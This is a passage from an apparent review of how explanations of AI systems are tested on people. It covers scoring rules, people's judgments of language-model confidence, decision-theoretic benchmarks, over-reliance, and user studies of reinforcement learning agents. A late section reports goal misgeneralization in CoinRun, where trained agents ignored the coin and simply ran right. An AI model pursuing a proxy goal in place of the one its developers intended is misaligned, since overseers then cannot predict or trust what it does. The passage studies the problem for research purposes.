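The last term does not depend on the report, and (*q* − *b*)² is zero only when the report equals the belief. Dimitriadis and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if an honest report minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if only an honest report does. The Brier score is strictly proper. Paying participants based on ECE is unsafe, because a participant who knows her overall accuracy can get a perfect score by reporting it as her confidence every time.

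Another problem with paying people by the Brier score is that cautious people may move their answers towards 50% to avoid a big loss. Economists therefore often use the score to set people's chance of winning a fixed prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a version in which someone who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning $8 if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. If she believes the event is 80% likely, that gives her an 84% chance overall, higher than any other report would.

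People do not always respond as the theory predicts. Reporting 70% changes the two chances to 91% and 51%, which looks attractive and lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point. Danz and colleagues gave participants a known probability to report, and those who saw the exact payoffs misreported it more often, usually by giving a number closer to 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports an error rate above 40% when people saw the payoffs, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful.

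This effect may depend on the screen design. In slides on their own experiments, Healy and Kagel report very little misreporting on easy questions, even when participants could see the payoffs. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several methods online. According to a summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretically sound methods did not always produce better data than simply asking. It seems sensible by default to tell participants that honest answers pay best and to leave out the payoff table.

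### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a language model's explanations how likely its answers are to be right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and gave the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are far behind current ones.

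The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model internally assigned to its chosen answer. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the same comparison for AUC. The table gives calibration error and AUC for the model's own confidence, for the 122 people who saw ordinary explanations, and for people who saw explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

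| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2: ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2: AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini: ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini: AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. The AUC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. If the actual calculation didn't either, people who repeated round numbers would look worse at telling answers apart than they were. The calibration gap was large for the exam questions, where people mostly overestimated the AI, but small for trivia.

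Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get an even spread of model confidence, they included unusually many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so people with a fair idea of its general ability would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. This cannot explain the PaLM2 result, because PaLM2's accuracy was about the same in the experiment (50%) as on the full set (51%).

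### Longer explanations and unsure wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write new explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Each came in a long version, a short version and a version of about nine words with no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The 179 participants gave lower probabilities when the wording was less sure and higher ones when the explanation was longer.

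The extra length made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to AUC as if it did. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words.

The matched-wording results in the table are simulated. In the experiment, the wording did not depend on the model's confidence, so the researchers afterwards kept only the answers where the two happened to match, for example where GPT-3.5 sounded sure and its confidence was above 75%. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649. This is a little over half of the improvement in the table,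 though the average includes some poor cut-offs. People might also do better if the wording matched throughout, because they could learn that it reflects the model's confidence.

Participants' confidence matched the facts more closely, but their answers did not improve. On the exam questions, they also chose an answer themselves, and they picked the AI's 82% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they rarely knew a better one. The wording would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask a colleague.

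The method also needs a model whose confidence is informative, and how informative it is still varies in newer models. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on maths problems had an AUC of 0.50 when the model stated it before solving the problem and 0.79 when it did so afterwards. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' stated confidence is more closely related to whether they decide to answer than to whether they are right. An explanation that repeats this stated confidence could therefore mislead people about which answers to doubt.

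### Warning people about a model's limits

Another approach is to tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and an AI that judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the lesion, the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. They then rated the prediction's trustworthiness, its accuracy and their own trust in it, each from 0 to 100.

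Five groups each received a different introduction. One saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions and one saw an example of each. The fifth saw an example of each and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and each of six benchmarks, including the AI's accuracy on the cases each person saw. The group that learned about the AI's limits differed from the group without examples in three of the six analyses of trust and four of the six of estimated accuracy. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

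Which of the five sets of cases a person saw explained about a third of the variation in distance from the benchmarks, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but the same pattern would appear if nobody had noticed anything. If everyone always answered 70%, their distance would be zero for a set on which the AI was 70% accurate and 30 points for a set on which it was 40% accurate, so the set would explain all the variation. The ratings themselves are better evidence of whether people noticed, and the sets explained only 6–7% of the variation in those.

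This measure also says nothing about discrimination, because someone who gives the AI's average accuracy in every case has a distance of zero.

### Confidence labels that fit and labels that don't

Many systems display their confidence next to their advice. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

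On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was appropriate, meaning that the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they received the advice. On seven other puzzles, the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The remaining five puzzles had medium-confidence labels.

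Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels well calibrated, but they are closer to perfect discrimination, since a calibrated AI is still wrong one time in five when its stated confidence is 80%. The researchers also suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence was miscalibrated, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But the accuracy results can be explained without that ability. Anyone who follows high-confidence advice and ignores low-confidence advice will be more accurate when the labels fit and less accurate when they don't.

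All participants saw both kinds of label from the same AI, in the same order and on different puzzles. The experiment therefore shows that people take confidence labels largely at face value, but not whether they would learn to ignore an AI whose labels were always unreliable. Testing that would require giving such an AI to a separate group.

### What questionnaires can measure

In most user studies, researchers also ask people directly about their trust, satisfaction or understanding. In 2018, the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which people rate how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and useful for their goals. Trust scales collect similar ratings of the system. Ventura and colleagues used a 30-item trust scale before and after the 15 cases.

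These scales are a legitimate way to measure attitudes, which matter for some purposes. Only the user can say that an explanation was tedious or confusing, and a person who dislikes explanations may stop reading them. Comparing self-rated understanding with a test of actual understanding also shows who overestimates how much they understand.

Researchers go wrong when they use the ratings in place of the test. On one item of the satisfaction scale, people rate whether the explanation helps them judge when to trust the system. Agreement shows only that they feel able to judge, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants felt surer after longer explanations that did not help them. Self-reports may also depend more on the person than on the system. Once Ventura and colleagues accounted for people's general inclination to trust AI, scores on the trust scale no longer differed significantly between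 the five introductions.

Participants may not distinguish between the concepts they are asked about, either. In the same study, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 with each other. Participants' answers to the 30 items of the trust scale were also highly consistent. Psychologists regard this as a sign of a good scale, but it only means that the items measure the same attitude, not that the attitude is justified.

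An explanation that increases people's trust in an AI doesn't necessarily improve their calibration, because it may make them overconfident. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. Raising people's average confidence in it from 60% to 70% brings them to the right level, but raising it from 70% to 80% makes them overconfident. Raising it from 60% to 80% turns ten points of underconfidence into ten points of overconfidence. A trust scale could show an improvement in all three cases.

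Ventura and colleagues compared participants' trust ratings with the AI's accuracy by converting the average rating to a number between 0 and 1. This conversion treats a rating of 4 out of 5 as a claim that the AI is right 75% of the time, but no participant made such a claim.

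## Calculating how much an explanation could help

Suppose a well-run study finds that loan officers decide no better with explanations than without them. The explanations may have been poor, or the officers may have ignored them. Or the applications may have contained nothing that could have improved the officers' decisions, so even a perfect explanation would have failed. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the highest score anyone could have reached with the information on the screen. Guo and colleagues, who value explanations by how much they improve decisions, show how to calculate this score.

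### The score of an ideal decision-maker

The method comes from research on charts. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, give the example of someone deciding whether to salt a car park before a cold night. The problem has four parts:

- The states are the possible facts that the person doesn't know yet, here whether it will freeze.
- The actions are salting and not salting.
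- The payoff is 0 for a right choice, −10 for salting needlessly and −100 for leaving ice.
- The signal is whatever the person sees before choosing, here a forecast. The expected low is always 5°C, but some forecasts are more uncertain than others, so the chance of frost is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

The calculation uses an imaginary rational agent that knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Without a forecast, it knows only that about 8% of nights are frosty. Never salting loses about 8 points a night and always salting loses about 9, so it never salts. Its average score, −7.96, is the rational baseline. With the forecast, it salts when the chance of frost is 10.6% or 15.9%, and its average rises to −5.69. This is the rational benchmark, and nobody with the same forecast can beat it on average.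 The value of the information is the difference between the two averages, 2.27 points.

In general, for a state *s*, an action *a*, a payoff *u* and a signal *v*, with E for the average:

baseline = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

benchmark = E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*]]

value of information = benchmark − baseline

A display that showed only the expected low would be worth nothing here, however clear it was, because the number is the same every night.

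A high score can also mislead. Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used displays of bus arrival times to decide when to leave. The original researchers reported that, with one display, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the maximum. But someone who always left at the same time without looking at the display would have earned 90–96% of the maximum, depending on the scenario.

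### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Let *X* be the features of a case, *Ŷ* the AI's output and *Z* an explanation computed from the two. If *R* is the rational agent's benchmark with the signals in brackets, Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

An explanation can't improve the decisions of an agent that has the features and the AI's output, because the agent could compute the explanation itself. Seeing the explanation can't make those decisions worse either, because the agent can ignore it. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. By the same reasoning, if the agent has all the AI's inputs, the AI's output can't improve its decisions.

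Even so, AI advice often helps people a great deal, because people need effort to work things out and the rational agent doesn't. Telling someone that 391 is 17 times 23 also adds no information beyond the number itself in this sense, but it saves her some work. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes such results to the assumption that the observer can compute without limit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Computation can increase information by this measure.

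An explanation must therefore work by helping people do something they would otherwise do badly. Guo and colleagues describe two ways it could help. A person may perceive the details of a case imprecisely, and a bar chart may draw her attention to the low savings she had skimmed past. Or she may have the right beliefs but choose badly, and the explanation may help her judge whether the AI is right this time. Someone with no idea how the features or the AI's answers relate to the truth has no basis for judging the explanation. The explanation would have to include that information directly, for instance by giving the probability that the AI is right.

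Guo and colleagues also dispute the view that an explanation has to let people check the AI's answer. Telling a doctor that the AI is often wrong does not help her check any single diagnosis, but it may lead her to rely on what she can see for herself.

Proposition 1 does not always apply when someone is trying to understand an AI system rather than use its advice. Two models can give the same output for the same input but compute it differently. An explanation based on the model's internal workings can help even an ideal reasoner determine which of the two models it is dealing with, because the explanation is not computed from the input and output alone.

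### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which researchers can calculate in order:

| Value | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Benchmark with the features − baseline | How much anyone could gain by using the features well |
| Human-complementary | Benchmark with the features − benchmark with people's own decisions | How much of the available information people's decisions leave out |
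| Behavioural | People's average payoff with the explanation − their average without it | How much the explanation helped |

In the benchmark based on people's own decisions, the rational agent sees only what people decided without the explanation and makes the best use of that. If most of the applicants that officers refuse would repay, the agent approves all the applicants they refuse. The theoretic value depends only on the decision problem, so it is the same for every explanation. To compare explanations, researchers can calculate what the agent would score with each explanation alone.

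In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one scores 0.5 either way. Using hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline. Similar past cases were worth more on their own than feature attributions, but all the explanations were worth far less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to study the X-ray. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions left most of the potential unused.

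However, no doctor saw an explanation in this example. The "human decisions" came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports, and the researchers chose the score of 0.5 for demonstration. The 0.12 is an estimate of the room for improvement under one scoring rule, and no explanation has been shown to achieve it.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their decisions without explanations captured about a fifth of the available value. Heatmaps of the words that influenced the AI's predictions raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to people's own decisions, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure,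 but that is doubtful because Proposition 1 implies that an explanation can help without containing any new information. In the hotel experiment, even heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points.

The framework also applies to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model computes its outputs internally. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The reader's task was to decide, from a prompt and a response, which kind of model had written the response. The explanations described one to five patterns in the model's internal activity, which the researchers extracted with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Three patterns were enough to give an ideal reader nearly all the available value. The actual reader's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three patterns and 4 points with five, so it left much of the information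 unused. But this reader was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for people.

### Pointing people to what they have missed

If people leave information unused, an explanation could point it out. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 421 people, who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people would struggle to interpret them. One AI used all six facts, and another, about equally accurate, used only the four that people understood.

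With the six-fact AI, people's average error fell by 6.0 percentage points without an explanation and by 5.9 with an ordinary feature attribution. It fell by 6.9 when the attribution also highlighted the facts that let the AI add most to people's own estimates. With the four-fact AI, the error fell by only 5.3 points with highlighting. Highlighting seems to help when the AI has something to add, but the researchers designed this task to give the AI that advantage.

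The two AIs also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much an AI can help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise says that a better benchmark score suggests an AI's answers are worth more on their own, but its usefulness as an assistant depends on what they are worth combined with the person's knowledge.

### When there are only two points to gain

Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 100 loan applicants will repay, and is right about 80 of them. It is right about 66 of the 70 applicants with a salary, but only 14 of the 30 who are self-employed. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing the AI's prediction for the self-employed gets 16 of them right instead of 14. The best policy therefore gets 66 + 16 = 82 applicants right, compared with 80 for always following the AI. For someone who already has the AI's answer, looking at the application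 can add at most two correct predictions.

Now suppose officers score 78 without explanations and 80 with them. They have gained two of a possible four points. But they could also have scored 80 by following an instruction to copy the AI every time. Measured from that baseline, they have gained none of the remaining two points, which require telling applicants apart. A study that reported only the two-point gain would not show this.

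Such a small gain is also hard to detect. With a one-tailed test at the 5% level and 80% power, each group would need about 5,140 independent decisions. If each officer makes 20 decisions, and decisions by the same officer correlate at 0.05, each group would need about 500 officers. Detecting even the gain from a perfect explanation, which would raise the score from 78 to 82, would take about 120 officers per group. A study with 50 per group would miss that gain about half the time, so a null result would be only weak evidence that the explanation doesn't help.

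### What the benchmark takes for granted

To find the best policy in this example, officers would have to learn how often the AI is right about self-employed applicants. It is right about 14 out of 30, which is so close to half that they would need to see about 1,400 such cases to be reasonably sure that reversing the AI was better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can't call people's decisions biased unless they gave them enough information to find the best one. In an invented example of too little information, participants learn how accurate a flight-delay model is but not how often flights are late. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only ten had given participants enough information.

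Researchers have to estimate these frequencies too. If the AI's true accuracy on self-employed applicants were 55%, it would still get 14 or fewer right in nearly one in four samples of 30, and reversing its answers because of such a sample would be a mistake. Photographs and texts make the problem worse because every case is unique, so in a naive calculation the rational agent can memorise the answers and score 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the benchmark on cases they had set aside. They warn that people who see the ungrouped cases could then beat the calculated maximum.

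People can also beat it if they know something that isn't in the data, for example from talking to the patient. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this. The test pairs patients who look nearly identical in the data and repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs at random. If the doctors knew nothing extra, the swapped decisions should match the outcomes about as well as the real ones. For patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract, the real decisions matched better, so the doctors were using information that a standard risk score lacked. The score was still arguably more accurate than they were. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) also found that human judgement can improve an algorithm's predictions in particular cases even when the algorithm is better on average.

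Guo and colleagues suggest adding people's own decisions to the features and recalculating the benchmark. If the benchmark rises, the higher figure becomes the limit. This helps, but the corrected limit may still be too low because a yes-or-no decision reveals only part of what a doctor knows.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Common measures of reliance count following wrong advice as over-reliance, even if following it was the best bet at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead defines reliance as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level of reliance is that of the rational agent, and anything above it is over-reliance.

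Their framework splits the shortfall in people's scores into two parts. Let *R* be the benchmark, *B* the person's score and *R*ₘ the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as she does but picks the cases perfectly. Δ is the benchmark minus the baseline, which here is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Then:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / Δ

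Suppose an officer and an AI agree on 60 of 100 applications and are right about 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right about 18 of the 20 applicants with long credit histories and 8 of the 20 with short ones. If the officer always follows the AI, 76 decisions are correct. The best policy is to follow it only for applicants with long histories, which gives 80 correct decisions.

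The officer follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, ten more than she should. Someone who also followed it 30 times but chose the best cases for doing so would score 78 on average. The officer follows it for 18 long histories and 12 short ones, so her expected score is 76. Of the four points available, she loses two by following the AI too often and two by following it in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust it less would address only the first problem.

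Guo and colleagues applied this split to an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning about the AI would have helped little. In a study of re-arrest predictions, people who decided before seeing the AI's answer had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. The original comparison of accuracy had shown no clear difference.

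They also analysed the hotel-review experiment and found that, in every explanation condition, people would have done better by copying the AI. Even the rational agent scored only slightly higher than someone who copied the AI. The later analysis found plenty of room for improvement in the same experiment because its baseline was a guess made without reading the review. Explanations could therefore raise people's accuracy by 10 points and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone.

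## Why reinforcement learning agents are harder to test with

A bank can check a loan decision by waiting to see whether the customer repays. It is much harder to check a single action by a reinforcement learning agent, such as one that manages a customer's credit month by month. Suppose the agent raises the credit limit in March and the customer defaults two years later. The increase may have been a mistake, or a good decision followed by a bad one.

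Few researchers test explanations of reinforcement learning agents on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL). An earlier version of the survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found them in 12 of 49, so the share did not grow with the field. It is about double the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at machine-learning conferences, though the two counts used different methods.

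### No answer key for single actions

To balance a prediction test or measure over-reliance, experimenters need to know the correct output for each input. Towers and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no such labels. The agent only receives rewards, often long after the actions that earned them.

Experimenters can still ask people to predict the agent's next action and check their predictions against what it does. But if they can't balance the test, someone who is good at the game will predict a strong agent's actions correctly most of the time, even without understanding the agent.

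If the agent works in a simulator, the experimenter can partly fill this gap. She restarts the game from the same state many times for each possible action, and lets the agent carry on after that action. The average total reward that follows an action is called its value. By comparing these values, she can find states in which the agent passed over a better action, and include them in the test. The values depend on how the agent plays afterwards, so a good move may look bad because the agent fails to follow it up.

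### One move in a long game

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Their example is a simple game in which an agent controls a soldier who should protect a villager from skeletons. If the soldier steps north, it may be going to defend the villager, to kill a skeleton or to get itself killed. Someone who predicts the step correctly could believe the soldier has any of these three goals.

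Asking participants to predict several actions in a row gives more information than asking for one, but they are less likely to get the whole sequence right. If her mistakes are independent, a participant with an 80% chance of predicting each action correctly will get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time.

An agent's next action can also be too easy to predict. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained several agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, and one of them chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Anyone who noticed this could predict its actions perfectly without knowing what it was trained to do. Experimenters should therefore compare people's accuracy with the accuracy they would get by always naming the agent's most common action.

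Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, ran an early next-action test, also with Ms. Pac-Man. Their explanations were saliency maps that shaded each object in the maze by its influence on the agent's choice. To measure this influence, a program painted over the object and recalculated the agent's own estimate of the action's value:

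influence of an object = estimated value with the object − estimated value without it

Forty people watched ten clips that each stopped just before a crucial move. Half the people then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same frames. Those who saw the maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly, compared with 56.5% for the screenshot group.

The difference was not significant, but with 20 people per group the 95% interval runs from about 6 points worse to 9 points better. The maps also replaced the screenshots, so people who saw the maps had less information about the walls and couldn't easily tell what each object was. They still did as well as the others, so the maps probably contained something useful. The experiment can't show how much the maps would add for someone who can also see the game.

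### Explanations that contain the answer

A natural explanation of an agent's behaviour can give away the answer to a test question. If people are told "The agent will go left to eat the pellet", asking them to predict its next action is pointless. Gyevnar and Towers point out similar conflicts for other tests. An explanation that states the agent's goal can't be used when people are asked to identify that goal, and a counterfactual explanation usually reveals the answer to a counterfactual question. As with classifiers, experimenters can test people on different cases from the ones explained, but then the results also depend on how well the explanation of one state applies to another.

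Qian and colleagues' user study has this problem. They approximated an agent with a decision tree and asked 50 people, who could see the tree as they answered, which action it would choose in four states. In the paper's worked example, Feature 13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so the reader takes the right-hand branch, and two more comparisons lead to action 7. A participant can do this without knowing what Feature 13 is, and the researchers acknowledge that their features have no explicit meaning. The test measures whether people can follow a decision tree, and it scores them against the tree's choice, which may differ from the agent's.

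A partial remedy is to ask about something the explanation leaves out. For example, if the explanation describes the agent's next action, researchers can ask people to name its goal. Gyevnar and Towers suggest giving one group only a plain description of the next action, as a baseline that a real explanation should beat. But some clues are hard to remove. In Towers and colleagues' study of goals in Ms. Pac-Man, only one goal involved negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign.

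### Decisive moments are rare

An agent in a maze spends much of its time in corridors, where almost any player would keep going. If only one state in 100 involves a decision that matters, a test with ten random states will include no such decision about 90% of the time. A test would need 299 random states to have a 95% chance of including at least one, far more than most participants would sit through.

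Iyer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing clips that ended at crucial moves. A less subjective way is to have a program pick the states where the agent's value estimates for the best and worst actions differ most. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (Saulières, 2025) describes summaries of critical states, a type of explanation in which states are selected for a similar reason.

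People's accuracy on selected states does not show how well they would predict the agent in general, so experimenters should report it separately. The program can also skip a state in which the agent is about to make a serious mistake, because if the agent's estimates don't account for the danger, all its actions will seem about equally good.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Asking people for the agent's goal avoids the problem of single actions, but many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the following change never affects which policies are optimal:

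R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′, and R′ is the new one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ gives each state a number, which must be 0 for states that end the episode and can be anything for the others. Researchers call this change potential shaping and often use it to speed up training, for example by rewarding an agent for getting closer to its target.

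The change works because the extra terms cancel. Suppose the agent enters a state on its first step and leaves it on its second. Entering adds γΦ for that state, and leaving subtracts Φ one step later, which the discount reduces to γΦ. Over a whole episode, only −Φ for the starting state remains. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For example, suppose a lending agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either close an account now for a reward of 10, or raise the account's limit for no immediate reward and earn 20 at the next step, when the customer repays and the account closes. Let Φ be 50 for an account with a high limit and 0 otherwise.

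| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the account now | 10 | 10 |
| Raising the limit | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 |
| Repayment at the next step | 20 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Total for closing now | 10 | 10 |
| Total for raising the limit | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 45 + 0.9 × (−30) = 18 |

The original function appears to reward repayment, while the shaped one appears to reward high limits and punish repayment. An optimal agent would raise the limit under either function.

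Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that two reward functions that produce identical behaviour can't be told apart from any number of demonstrations. Even more reward functions fit the behaviour within a single environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the behaviour of agents that choose better actions more often but keep some randomness also reveals nothing about the rewards for situations that never arise.

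Confusing two reward functions that differ only by shaping or scaling does little harm, because someone who mistakes the shaped version of the lender's reward for the original will still correctly predict what an optimal agent does. A goal test should therefore not offer both versions as rival answers. Confusion matters when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the situations people have seen but different behaviour elsewhere.

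### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had required the same behaviour throughout training, and the agents had apparently learned to go right.

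They might also have been heading for the wall where each level ends. To find out, Langosco and colleagues tested an agent with a wall that it could pass through. Each hypothesis predicts different behaviour in at least one of the three situations:

| Situation | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the wall" | "Go right" | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end, as in training | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end | Went to the right end |
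| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Ignores the coin | Ignores the coin | Generally ignored the coin |
| Wall the agent can pass through | Depends on where the coin is | Stops at the wall | Carries on through it | Carried on in all 114 cases |

The agent's success rate alone could have hidden the problem by looking like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%.

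A test of explanations therefore needs states in which rival hypotheses about the agent predict different actions. People who think the agent is after the coin and people who think it just goes right will give the same answers on ordinary levels, however many they see. A single level in which the agent has already passed the coin can distinguish the two groups. Experimenters have to identify the rival hypotheses first, for example by asking people in a pilot study what they think the agent is doing.

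CoinRun also shows that the reward used in training may be the wrong answer key for a goal test. A participant who answered "go right" would have understood this agent, but would be marked wrong if the key was "collect the coin". Before using an agent in a study, researchers can check its goal by observing it in states where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. They can also vary the training more. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. But a study that uses only agents that learned the intended goal can't show whether explanations would help people spot one that has learned the wrong goal.

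Different parts of the same agent can point to different goals. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future rewards. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight past that point. An explanation could describe the critic accurately and still mislead people about where the agent will go.

### Agents that fall short of their own goal

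An agent may also learn the right goal but pursue it badly. Towers and colleagues noticed in videos that their agents occasionally made moves that did not suit their goals. If an agent trained to survive walks into a ghost, it looks like one trained to lose a life. A participant who understands the goal may then predict the wrong move, and one who is inferring the goal from the agent's moves may name the wrong goal.

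Towers and colleagues suggest better algorithms and longer training, perhaps 200 million steps instead of the 10 million they used. Experimenters can also score every agent on every reward function on the list. If the agent trained to survive lasts no longer than the one trained to eat dots, even a perfect observer might struggle to tell them apart. Next-action tests have an advantage because the correct answer is whatever the agent did, even if it was a mistake.

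### Seeing human intentions in behaviour

Gyevnar and Towers note that people tend to attribute intentions to autonomous agents as they do to other people. One of Iyer and colleagues' clips shows how this can lead to wrong predictions. Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% predicted that she would go left, and all but one of this group's explanations mentioned the cherry. She went down, as 60% of the people with saliency maps had predicted, because the maps had drawn their attention to the pellets. People with maps also did better on one other clip, but worse on a third.

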